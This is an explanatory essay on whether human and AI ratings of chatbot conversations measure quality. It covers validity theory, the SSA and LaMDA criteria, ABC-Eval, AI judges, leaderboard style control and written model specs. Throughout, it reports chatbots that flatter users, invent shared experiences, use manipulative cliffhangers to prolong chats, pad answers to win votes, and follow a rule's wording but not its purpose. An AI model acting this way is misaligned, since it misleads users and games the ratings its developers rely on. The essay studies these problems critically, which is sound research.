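Pleading kept people chatting longer than a polite farewell did, but a cliffhanger, which claims no feelings, worked much better. The extra engagement came from curiosity and anger, and the researchers found no sign that enjoyment or guilt contributed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative answer, three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. Guilt might matter more after months with the same companion than after 15 minutes.

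In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. A developer who measured quality by minutes or messages would still have preferred the manipulative answers.

### The case for warmth

Comfort is a benefit even when it is brief. Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking versions left people in a better mood right after a conversation, although this effect weakened over the month. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research showing that AI companions eased loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. A chatbot can make people feel heard by responding carefully to what they say, without claiming to share their feelings.

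A cold chatbot can also hurt people. At the end of the four-week trial, participants could say goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. With the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% with any other version. In the ChatGPT trial, the professional voice more often failed to offer support than the expressive one, and heavy users of the professional voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

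Many people also seek companionship from AI. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used it for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Some of them presumably understood what they were talking to. Someone who asks a chatbot to play an affectionate character can enjoy "I missed you" as fiction, and a blanket rule against chatbots claiming a relationship would spoil that.

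A high rating doesn't show what kind of character the user had agreed to. A general assistant trained partly on ratings from people who asked for an affectionate character may say "I missed you" to someone who only wanted help with a tax form.

### What one conversation cannot show

Some effects of a warm chatbot develop only after a rater has filled in the form. Kirk and colleagues had a separate group of 1,506 people talk to the model in a single session and questioned them again about a month later. In this group, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on people's belief that AI was conscious or on their intention to seek AI companionship. Both effects appeared after a month of regular conversations, so better questions at the end of the first conversation would probably not have revealed them.

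Other effects show up only when raters are compared with people who did something else. A rater who reports that a conversation cheered them up can't know whether a month of discussing policy or phoning a friend would have been better for them.

Asking people whether they would talk to the chatbot again at least covers more than the current conversation, but they may say yes because they enjoyed it, because it was useful, or because they have become attached to something they no longer like as much. In the four-week trial, 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. This pattern was about 4 percentage points more common with the relationship-seeking versions. If these people said they would come back, a rubric that rewards repeat use would count their answers in the chatbot's favour.

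## Do the ratings measure what they are named for?

Someone who says they would talk to a chatbot again probably means it and would give the same answer tomorrow. The answer is reliable in that sense, but it can still mislead a developer who takes it as a sign of a good conversation. Psychologists have been developing ways to check such interpretations since the 1950s, mostly for tests of intelligence and personality, and their methods also apply to chatbot ratings.

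### Five ways to check a measure

An employer who has job applicants arrange wooden blocks to predict their job performance can easily check the test against how they later perform. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with harder cases such as anxiety, for which no single outcome is a definitive measure. To check a test of such a construct, including conversational quality, a tester has to gather several kinds of evidence and see whether they fit together.

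The table lists the main kinds of evidence, with a driving test as the example.

| Evidence | Question | Driving test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the whole quality? | A test without any night driving leaves out part of safe driving |
| Agreement with other measures (convergent validity) | Do different methods give similar results? | Examiners' marks should match a recorder's data on speed and braking |
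| Separation from other qualities (discriminant validity) | Does the score differ from scores for other things? | Marks shouldn't depend on how likeable the candidate is |
| Prediction | Does the score predict what it should? | Drivers with high marks should have fewer accidents |
| Consequences | What happens when people use the test? | Learners may practise only on the test route |

In an example that Cronbach and Meehl invented, students' scores on a test rise with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 0.50). The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also rise with how tense a student's fraternity brothers think he is (0.45) and with scores on another anxiety scale (0.68), but they are almost unrelated to students' career aims. A test of ambition should show some link with career aims, so anxiety is the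 better explanation.

A correlation can also be too high. Older children do better on intelligence tests, but Cronbach and Meehl would distrust a test question whose results correlated 0.95 with age, because it would measure little besides age. If specificity ratings correlated that strongly with reply length, a developer could get nearly the same information by counting words, without paying raters.

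### When two scores share a method

Two scores can agree because they measure the same quality, or because the same people produced them in the same way. To distinguish these explanations, *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) recommends measuring several qualities by several methods and comparing all the correlations. One of its examples is a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive at school, each once through other pupils' ratings and once through a word-association test.

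| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different qualities, both from pupils' ratings | 0.63 to 0.78 |
| The same quality, from pupils' ratings and the word test | 0.10 to 0.16 |

The second row should have the higher numbers if both methods worked, but it has the lower ones. Pupils' opinion of a child's courtesy predicted their opinion of the child's honesty well, but barely predicted the child's courtesy score on the word test. The word test was unreliable, which lowers the correlations in the second row, but correcting for that raises them only to between about 0.2 and 0.3. We can't tell from the figures which method was at fault. Campbell and Fiske call the pattern "almost total invalidity" and identify the halo effect as the first known case of a method distorting scores in this way.

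They also describe reliability and validity as regions on a single continuum. Agreement between two measurements is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. When the same crowdworker answers two questions about the same reply on the same screen, agreement between the answers falls near the reliability end.

### Do consequences count?

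Psychologists disagree about whether the last row of the driving-test table belongs there. Samuel Messick, a psychologist, proposed in 1987 that a measure's consequences should be fundamental to its validity, according to *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for using social science methods to evaluate AI. He thought validity belonged to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. If learners practise only on the test route, a pass no longer means what examiners think it means.

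Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offered a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition leaves out the consequences of using the test. A breathalyser that responds to alcohol would be valid even if the police used it only on people they disliked, although that would be wrong.

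The two views lead to different descriptions of OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings. If the ratings accurately reflect how pleased users are when they give them, then under the simpler definition they are a valid measure of pleasure, and the mistake was to train a model on them as if they measured quality. For Messick, a developer who trains on the ratings is interpreting them as a measure of quality, and a model that flatters its users is evidence against that interpretation. Both sides could object to the training, so they disagree partly about what to call the problem.

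Training also brings the two views closer together. Once a chatbot has learned to pad its answers, for example, longer answers can score higher without containing more information. Differences in information then no longer cause most of the differences in scores, so the measure begins to fail the simpler definition too.

That definition also requires the attribute to exist, which is doubtful for overall conversational quality. If a therapist values challenge and a lonely user values comfort, there may be no single quality for their ratings to measure.

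### SSA and human-likeness

To check SSA against another measure, Adiwardana and colleagues at Google repeated their fixed-prompt test but asked crowdworkers whether each reply looked like one a human might give. Replies from chatbots with higher SSA scores were also judged more human-like, and a straight-line fit between the two measures accounted for 96% of the variation (R² = 0.96).

The result is weaker than it looks, partly because it comes from a handful of chatbots and one set of human replies. If there were six data points, the true R² could be anywhere from about 0.67 to almost 1, even with a fit this close.

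The data points also run from weak chatbots to people. Over a range that wide, almost everything that improves with general ability will improve together. Across versions of Meena, for example, SSA in live conversations had an R² of 0.93 with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people say next. Perplexity is different from being sensible or specific, but better models did better on all three.

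The comparison left out two chatbots that might have broken the pattern, XiaoIce and Mitsuku, because it used fixed prompts and the researchers tested those two only in live conversations. XiaoIce had a low SSA despite its empathy and personality. Mitsuku had won the Loebner Prize, a contest for human-like chatbots, five times, but its SSA of 56% was the same as Cleverbot's. These results are only suggestive, because the researchers tested a reduced version of XiaoIce and a different version of Mitsuku from the one that competed.

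Both measures also came from crowdworkers who read single replies to fixed prompts, so any liking they had for chatty or fluent replies could have raised both scores. A more independent check might compare SSA with how often people mistake a chatbot for a human after a long conversation.

A correlation between chatbots' average scores is also poor evidence about individual replies, which are what a system compares when it chooses among 16 candidates from one model. People are often unspecific, so a chatbot that always chose its most specific candidate could become less like a person.

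The better SSA measures human-likeness, the less reason there is to expect it to penalise a chatbot for claiming experiences it never had. A human might easily say "I've been there once" about Fiji, so a rater who answers the question correctly should call Meena's reply human-like.

### A correlation that comes from the form

LaMDA's rubric makes it hard to check whether its three criteria measure different things. Raters can mark a reply as interesting only if they have marked it as specific, so those two scores would be correlated even if the qualities were unrelated.

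Suppose one rater scores 1,000 replies and finds 800 of them sensible and 60% of those, or 480, specific. Suppose also that the rater would find 30% of replies interesting whether or not they were specific, so the two judgements are completely independent. These are the labels on the form:

| | Recorded as interesting | Not recorded as interesting |
|---|---|---|
| Specific (480 replies) | 144 | 336 |
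| Not specific (520 replies) | 0 | 520 |

The rater would have found 156 of the 520 replies in the bottom row interesting, but the form records none of them as interesting. As a result, the form shows a correlation of 0.43 between specificity and interestingness, although the two are uncorrelated in the rater's own judgment.

With *S* as the share of replies marked specific and *I* as the share marked interesting, the recorded correlation is always

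√[ I(1 − S) / (S(1 − I)) ]

This formula uses only the two percentages, so the correlation adds no information about whether interesting replies tend to be specific. LaMDA's percentages give a correlation of 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.30 after. The share of specific replies that were also interesting hardly changed, but someone who saw only the correlations might think that fine-tuning had made LaMDA's interesting replies less specific.

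The rule also turns three apparent measures into one four-step scale. A single rater can give a reply no points, one if it is sensible, two if it is also specific, or three if it is interesting as well. A mistake at the first step loses the reply all three points, so every difference in SSI partly reflects sensibleness.

### What predicted a good conversation

Adiwardana and colleagues suggested splitting sensibleness into parts such as consistency, common sense, relevance and factual correctness. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested many of these parts separately with their ABC-Eval method.

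Forty-six students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each, and rated every conversation afterwards. Professional annotators who hadn't taken part then applied 40 kinds of label. They judged eight qualities, such as relevance and engagingness, in three ways: for the whole conversation, for each reply, and by comparing two conversations. They also marked each reply for 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user or contradicting an earlier statement.

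Finch and colleagues measured how well each of the annotators' labels predicted the students' ratings of overall quality. Different people supplied the labels and the ratings, so one person's general impression couldn't have produced a link between them. This makes the study a more independent check than the comparison of SSA with human-likeness.

Emotional understanding, relevance and consistency were substantially related to quality, and contradicting common knowledge was among its strongest predictors. The annotators' labels for informativeness, correct use of facts and factual errors were poor predictors of quality.

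Statements about the chatbot's own life and preferences were poor predictors too, which is some evidence that people don't reward an invented life. But the label covered both dull and charming statements. Even a small preference could also matter if a developer optimised strongly for it.

Factual errors may have been weak predictors of the ratings because they were rare. Fewer than 1% of replies from one chatbot, Facebook's Blender2, contained one. Even at a rate of 1%, an error would appear in about 14% of conversations with 15 replies. If an error lowered a conversation's rating by half a point on the five-point scale, and ratings had a standard deviation of one point, errors would account for only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

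Rarity is probably not the whole explanation, though. The annotators found significantly different rates of factual error between every pair of the four chatbots, so some of the others must have made errors much more often than Blender2. The students may not have noticed these errors or minded them in a casual chat.

In either case, the result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. Cronbach and Meehl warn that the standard used to judge a test may be no better than the test. They imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test disagrees with that rating, the psychiatrist may be wrong. Similarly, if factual errors don't lower students' ratings, the ratings may be flawed.

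Ratings of whole conversations separated the qualities badly. Given the scores for some qualities, the others added relatively little information about overall quality. The annotators' general impression of a conversation might have influenced all eight scores, or they might have found it hard to sum up 30 messages in one number. Ratings of individual replies overlapped less, as did the 16 behaviours.

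The methods also varied in how often they detected a difference between two chatbots. The table totals the statistically significant differences across all labels of each kind. About 5% of comparisons would be significant by chance.

| Method | Significant differences between chatbots |
|---|---|
| Behaviours marked in each reply | 53 of 96 (55%) |
| Each reply rated from 1 to 5 | 26 of 48 (54%) |
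| Whole conversation rated from 1 to 5 | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Two conversations compared | 6 of 48 (13%) |

Sample size may explain why the last row seems to conflict with See and colleagues' experiment on rare words, in which comparisons revealed a large difference that a scale had missed. Their workers made about 300 judgements for each comparison, while Finch and colleagues had only 32 pairs of conversations for each pair of chatbots. With 32 pairs and no ties, one chatbot has to win at least 23 times for the difference to be significant. A method can also detect a difference without measuring the right quality. For example, a count of exclamation marks might separate the chatbots very well.

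The study used four chatbots available in 2021 and one group of annotators, so the order of the predictors could differ for newer systems. Finch and colleagues still recommend ratings of whole conversations as a cheap and robust measure of overall quality, but they object to using them to measure specific strengths and weaknesses.

### AI judges and their criteria

Developers often use AI models as raters, and these can also fail to distinguish between criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines Arena-Hard Auto, a test of 500 difficult questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena. An AI judge compared each model's answers with a reference model's, scoring correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict.

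For most pairs of criteria, the scores correlated above 0.93. Some of this correlation may be real, because a strong model tends to write answers that are both more correct and more complete. But correlations this high would be unlikely if many answers were well written but wrong, or the reverse.

The five scores also explained the overall verdict poorly, leaving 26% of its variation unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 71% to 91% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the settings. The judges may have responded to something the rubric doesn't name, or their verdicts may have been partly random. The instructions could also have contributed, since they asked judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject. An analysis that gives each criterion a fixed weight would count even sensible adjustments as unexplained variation.

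Feuer and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry method to turn the verdicts into a ranking of models, which hid these problems. The criteria then explained almost all of the variation (R² of about 0.998), so a developer who looked only at the ranking would think the rubric had worked as intended.

All four judges in that study are now old models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models and concluded that AI judges are broadly trustworthy in aggregate. But changing the rating scale shifted the judges' measured bias by up to 0.93 points, and more detailed instructions made them much less lenient when they marked answers as right or wrong. These judges rated sentiment, toxicity and accuracy, which are probably easier to define than what makes a reply interesting.

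### From a word to a percentage

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI researchers often go straight from a broad idea to a test without defining the idea precisely. Raters then have to rely on their own understanding of the word. Wallach and colleagues distinguish four levels of measurement, shown in the table for interestingness in LaMDA.

| Level | Interestingness in LaMDA |
|---|---|
| Broad idea | Everything people might mean by an interesting remark |
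| Explicit definition | Likely to catch attention or arouse curiosity, or unexpected, witty or insightful |
| Instrument | A question raters answer after two others, with a majority of five deciding |
| Measurement | 25.7% of the finished model's replies |

This helps show whether a problem lies in the definition or the instrument. The definition doesn't mention usefulness, and better-trained raters couldn't make up for that. The artificial correlation with specificity comes from the instrument, so rewriting the definition wouldn't remove it. Wallach and colleagues add that an explicit definition is much easier for people outside AI research to object to than one that exists only as instructions and scoring rules.

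They also answer a colleague's objection that current evaluations may be flawed but "kind of work". The objection has some merit for SSA, which correctly ranked GenericBot below DialoGPT. It is weaker when developers train on the scores, because training can turn a flaw that hardly affects a ranking into a habit of the model.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often researchers make such checks. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed tests of language models. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave evidence that the test measured what it was meant to measure, and the reviewers sometimes counted the researchers' own argument as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined the quality they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested,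 meaning the quality had many possible definitions or no clear one.

Only 13.0% of the tests used human ratings, so these figures mostly describe tests with answers that a program can check. Checking validity is probably harder for conversation, where raters may disagree about what a good reply is.

Researchers have ways to make these checks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds convergent and discriminant validity into a statistical model for groups of AI tests. For example, scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of other abilities. A similar analysis produced the three parts of the Social Sycophancy Scale.

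### Verdicts on five criteria

Sensibleness has the best support. It is supposed to catch irrelevance, inconsistency, lapses of common sense and factual errors. The first three predicted lower ratings from the students who talked to the chatbots, but raters often miss factual errors unless they look things up. A high score is therefore good evidence that replies make sense to an ordinary reader, but only weak evidence that they are true.

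GenericBot provides an unusually clean test of the specificity rating. Cronbach and Meehl recommend comparing groups that ought to differ, and the deliberately vague bot scored 0%, as expected. Specificity therefore detects empty replies. It is less convincing as a measure of quality, because it combines how well a reply fits the conversation with how much detail it contains. In ABC-Eval, relevance predicted quality and informativeness mostly didn't, so fit may matter more than detail.

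Interestingness is the least convincing of LaMDA's three criteria. Its definition covers insight, wit and surprise without distinguishing them, and it is impossible to tell from the recorded labels whether it is separate from specificity. Ji and colleagues, using a different questionnaire, found that ratings of interestingness are very repeatable, so raters seem to be responding to something consistent, most likely how well a reply holds their attention. The Doctor Fox experiments suggest that holding attention is not a reliable measure of content.

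Engagingness is at least partly distinct from human-likeness. Adiwardana and colleagues cite experiments by See and colleagues in which chatbots came close to people on engagingness but not on humanness. Engagingness measures reasonably well whether someone enjoyed a conversation but, judging by the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, it predicts lasting benefit poorly. Time spent and messages sent are even worse measures, as the experiments on prolonged goodbyes showed.

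An overall preference is, almost by definition, a valid record of which answer a particular group chose. Using it to measure which answer is better requires more evidence. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes two conditions for a valid judge. The judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and it should change when a small edit alters that quality. If the quality is accuracy, adding a compliment would test the first condition, and changing one date in a biography would test the second.

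They also found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot comparisons. Random guessing would match about half. The voters may still have judged the content, since better answers can also look different, and the crowdworkers in Anthropic's data tended to prefer truthful replies. But a reward model or an AI judge could agree with about two-thirds of such votes without being able to tell whether an answer is correct.

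## Rating designs that reduce the side effects

Developers who suspect that raters reward length or charm can add rules that count against a pleasing reply, adjust the scores for style, change who gives the ratings or when, count specific behaviours, or write down the character they want. All of these can help, but they can also reward something new.

### Rules that count against charm

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot that searches the web for evidence. The AI company DeepMind trained it on raters' choices between replies and on their judgements of whether it had broken specific rules. Several of these rules concern false intimacy. They forbid Sparrow to claim a body, feelings or a human identity, or to build a relationship with the user.

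Suppose a user's dog has died, and raters prefer a chatbot's false reply, "I lost my dog last year too," to an honest, sympathetic one by 60 to 40. A reward model trained on these preferences will score the false reply higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. A second model estimates that the false reply has a 90% chance of breaking a rule, compared with 5% for the honest one. If the developer subtracts a penalty multiplied by that chance, the false reply scores lower once the full penalty exceeds about 0.5 points. If the second model gives the false reply only a 30% chance of breaking a rule, the full penalty has to exceed about 1.6 points. A penalty that large would also greatly lower the scores of harmless replies that look a little like violations, such as "I'm so sorry."

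DeepMind asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, and they succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind (2022) reported that its original dialogue model broke the rules roughly three times as often. The 8% covers violations of all the rules, not just those involving false intimacy. Training on preference alone increased violations, which is good evidence that the raters' tastes conflicted with the rules. But raters still preferred Sparrow to the baseline models, so following the rules evidently didn't make it unpopular.

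Specific rules were also easier to apply. Raters' agreement was 0.53 with specific rules and 0.37 with a general one, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The main drawback of these rules is that someone has to think of each one in advance and collect judgements about it. A chatbot can also learn to follow a rule's wording but not its purpose. For example, "We never really get over losing them, do we?" doesn't explicitly claim a dog or feelings, but it still suggests that the speaker has lost a pet. A rule against claiming feelings may also teach a chatbot to deny very confidently that it has them, which raters can't check either.

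A rater who sees only one conversation will miss some harms. DeepMind found that training increased social bias, which may show up only as a pattern across many replies.

### Subtracting style from the score

The researchers behind Chatbot Arena left the votes alone and changed the calculation. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), they added four measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model, namely length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

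P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ turns the sum into a probability, and each β is the strength of a model. Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one measure of style, and its γ is how strongly votes go along with that difference. The calculation of *z* starts from

(A's amount − B's amount) / (A's amount + B's amount)

and then puts the result on a common scale. A gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore matters a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520.

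The regression estimates all the β and γ values together. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. If two equally strong models give answers that differ only in length, the one whose answer is one standard deviation longer should win 56% of the time. If they instead split the votes evenly, the adjusted ranking would put the wordier model about 43 points lower. A 100-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning 64% of votes.

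The formatting coefficients are hard to interpret separately. When LMSYS did not control for length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

LMSYS's "style control" moved some models a long way in the rankings. The table also includes a more recent example from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare chatbots. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studies the site in detail.

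| Leaderboard | Model | Original rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Compar:IA, July 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the calculation. An AI model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. That figure doesn't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, and the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length. Emoji had almost no effect of their own. With tone included, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude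 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of votes. The researchers think this is because some users asked for insults, with prompts such as "Roast me". A correction for tone would attribute some of that success to style, even though the chatbot had done what the user wanted.

Style control has been the default on Arena's main leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

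### Bias or clarity?

Suppose that answers with numbered steps beat plain paragraphs 60% of the time. Voters may prefer the steps because lists impress them, or because steps are easier to follow when, for example, fixing a leaking tap. The votes are the same in both cases, so the regression calculates the same coefficient and lowers the ratings of models that use lists by the same amount, even if the lists made their answers clearer.

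LMSYS acknowledged this problem from the start. Longer answers can also be better, for example when explaining its reasoning step by step makes a model more accurate.

Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA. Adjusting for formatting, length and several features of the language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. The models that voters preferred also used more formatting (a correlation of 0.60), but this doesn't show whether the formatting won them votes.

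They then compared the rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes. If style control removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking might match these tests better. The ranking adjusted for formatting alone matched all seven slightly worse, with the correlation on the broadest test falling from 0.72 to 0.70, but none of the differences was conclusive. The comparison isn't decisive anyway, because tests of mathematics or programming don't measure whether an answer is pleasant or easy to read.

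Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. They also call for an experiment that varies how an answer is presented but keeps its content the same. That would show whether formatting gets an answer more votes, but not whether voters are wrong to like it. To learn that, researchers would have to check, for example, whether people who get numbered steps for fixing a tap succeed more often.

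Correcting a leaderboard also doesn't change the votes themselves, which a developer may train on. In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, then received people's votes on it and had three days to improve it. The longer answer had won 72% of the decisive votes. After the second round of training, one chatbot's typical answer had grown from 61 tokens to 508. Even with style control, its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below, so the longer answers were probably better too. That is plausible because 61 tokens is only a few sentences. But the correction may not work well for such a large change, because it assumes that each additional step in relative length has the same effect.

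The coefficients don't transfer reliably between sites either. Huang and colleagues calculated a coefficient of 0.294 for lists in their first round, nearly ten times Chatbot Arena's figure. A developer who applied Arena's correction to that round would have removed too little of the effect of lists.

Another option is to shorten the examples a model learns from. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that cutting replies to a target length removed clarifying questions, hedges and lists along with padding. The models trained on the shortened replies didn't write shorter ones; their median length stayed within 12 characters of a neutral version's. A developer who wanted a concise chatbot could end up with one that is just as wordy and asks fewer questions.

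### Changing the rater

Experts can notice errors that crowdworkers miss, but they may still respond to presentation. *MedArena* (2026) describes a site where clinicians compare AI answers, and it adjusts for length, headers, lists, bold text and citations, allowing for the possibility that style could affect clinicians' ratings too. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers, experts and AI models to compare deliberately flawed answers. The ratings favoured answers with factual errors over answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

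Experts are also expensive, and training on their ratings may teach a chatbot to write for experts. A clinician may like a precise technical answer with six citations even if a patient can't use it.

DeepMind instead showed ordinary raters the evidence Sparrow had found for its answer to a factual question, and asked them whether the answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it. Sparrow's answers met both conditions 78% of the time. Reading evidence takes longer than giving an impression, but raters don't have to search for it themselves. The new risk is that the chatbot may learn to find quotations that suit its answers, and, as with LaMDA's groundedness score, a claim can have a source and still be false.

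An obvious way to reduce flattery is to collect ratings from someone other than the person being flattered. Chatbot Arena's users strongly preferred responses that agreed with invalid moral claims, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers showed almost no such preference, although the two groups also saw different conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that recruiting a more representative group of raters could also help.

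Raters who weren't part of the conversation have less reason to enjoy its compliments, but they also know less about the user's situation. Suppose a woman writes that her partner reads her messages and she wants to move out. An outside rater might prefer a reply that asks her to consider his side, because it sounds fair. She may know from years of experience that this is bad advice. Ratings from outsiders could therefore reward replies for sounding balanced, even when the advice is bad.

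### Changing the moment

Users who rate a chat as it ends haven't yet acted on the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann waited until participants had made their decisions before asking for their opinions, and found that people liked a more sycophantic chatbot less. They also asked whether participants would like the same chatbot or a different one for a future conversation. Participants knew that this choice would count for a randomly selected 1% of them, so they had a small reason not to answer out of politeness. Everyone answered at the same stage, so we can't tell whether the timing affected the result.

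Tone may matter less to people who have used a chatbot to get something done. *Mind the Style* (2026) compared a friendly chatbot with a direct one and found no significant difference in people's ratings of naturalness, helpfulness or preference. The friendly one averaged slightly higher for helpfulness (6.16 against 5.98) and slightly lower for preference (3.79 against 3.94).

Votes on Compar:IA follow a similar pattern. After a single message, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 15.8% higher odds of winning, controlling for length and language. After two or more messages, the advantage was only 3.1%. Users decided whether to continue, so those who did may have wanted different things from the start than those who stopped. Asking for votes after several messages is still an easy change for a site to try.

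Waiting weeks to ask for a rating is harder because many people never answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are happy with its advice a month after getting it. If 60% of the happy users answer a survey but only 20% of the unhappy ones do, 75% of the answers will be positive. People whose friendships ended after they followed the advice may also have stopped using the chatbot, in which case the developer can't ask them.

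Delayed ratings also reward luck. Users would give reckless investment advice a high score if it happened to make money, and sound advice a low score if they lost money by following it. A chatbot trained on many such ratings might learn to give timid advice, since people seldom blame an adviser for a chance they didn't take. To find out whether a delay helps, researchers could randomly assign users to rate a conversation either immediately or a month later.

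### Counting behaviours

Raters can also mark whether a reply does something specific, such as contradicting the user, without judging how good it is. The ABC-Eval method, which separated chatbots well in its validation study, divides 16 such behaviours into eight tasks. Finch and colleagues trained annotators for each task on three conversations written for training. After each conversation, annotators saw their mistakes with explanations. They qualified only if they made fewer than two or three mistakes on the third conversation, depending on the task.

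One of the labels marks replies in which the chatbot shares information about its life or experiences. A developer could use it to count claims about invented experiences, such as going on holiday, but the definition would have to exclude true statements, such as the chatbot naming the company that made it.

Agreement needs an even more careful definition, because a chatbot should agree when the user is right. To count inappropriate agreement, Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI grader first classify the user's claim as valid, invalid, contested or one of four other categories. The grader matched the human majority on 275 of 299 test cases. Three of the researchers had supplied the human labels and discussed their disagreements, so the grader might agree less often with people who labeled the cases independently.

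Labels like these make it possible to balance the training data, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend. Even with perfectly accurate raters, a reward model that can't tell true claims from false ones scores agreement higher if most claims are true. Equal numbers of true and false claims remove that incentive. If 70% of the claims were false, the same reward model would score disagreement higher by ln(70/30), or about 0.85, and a chatbot trained on it would become argumentative.

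Narrow questions can also predict what users think overall. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) used an AI model to answer nine questions about each of a set of conversations about computer problems. The questions covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the usefulness of citations, as well as overall satisfaction. A small neural network then learned to predict the scores of individual human judges, who used the scale in very different ways, from the AI's answers. Its predictions of satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, had a typical error of less than half a point, about half the error of the AI's unadjusted scores. Adjusting only the AI's answer to the satisfaction question helped, but the predictions were still poor.

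Hashemi and colleagues were still predicting satisfaction, so if a judge likes compliments, the network will learn that preference. The eight other questions would help a developer notice this only if one of them was about compliments.

Counting is slow because annotators have to go through a conversation once for each task. A simple count also gives an invented dog the same weight as an invented cure for cancer. And if a developer trains on the counts, the chatbot may learn to replace the listed behaviours with similar ones that aren't on the list. For example, it might stop saying "Great question!" and start saying "You've clearly thought hard about this."

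### Writing down the character

Some developers now publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The table summarises their guidance on three traits that ratings can distort.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
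|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Give constructive feedback instead of routine praise, and don't change the facts to suit how a question is phrased | Avoid sycophancy, and be tactful without becoming dishonest |
| Honesty | By default, don't mislead users with false statements or deliberate omissions | Don't tell even white lies, such as claiming to love an unwanted present |
| Dependence | Support users' relationships with other people (added in October 2025) | Encourage only the kinds of reliance that users would endorse on reflection |

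Both documents are far more explicit than asking raters which reply is better. They also cover cases that a rating of a single conversation would miss. For example, Anthropic accepts that people may turn to Claude for emotional support, but wants Claude to care whether they have other support too.

To train a model with a document, though, someone has to write situations where it applies, produce possible replies and decide which fit it best. OpenAI's document includes sample conversations with better and worse replies. Anthropic says Claude itself uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible replies.

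Suppose a user writes, "This is the poem I'm reading at my gran's funeral tomorrow. Is it good?" The poem is heartfelt, but the third verse is clumsy. One reply only praises the poem's affection. Another also offers to help with the third verse. A grader who cares most about honesty may choose the second reply. Another grader who has read the same document may choose the first, because they think the user is really asking for courage and nothing in that reply is untrue. If most graders prefer the gentler reply in cases like this, the model will learn that preference, whether or not the document was meant to encourage it.

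AI graders have the same difficulty. In the experiment at Meta, a rubric with a badly worded description of supportiveness increased inappropriate agreement. Written rules can also create unintended traits. Moonshot, for example, suspected that penalising flattery had made Kimi K2 overconfident.

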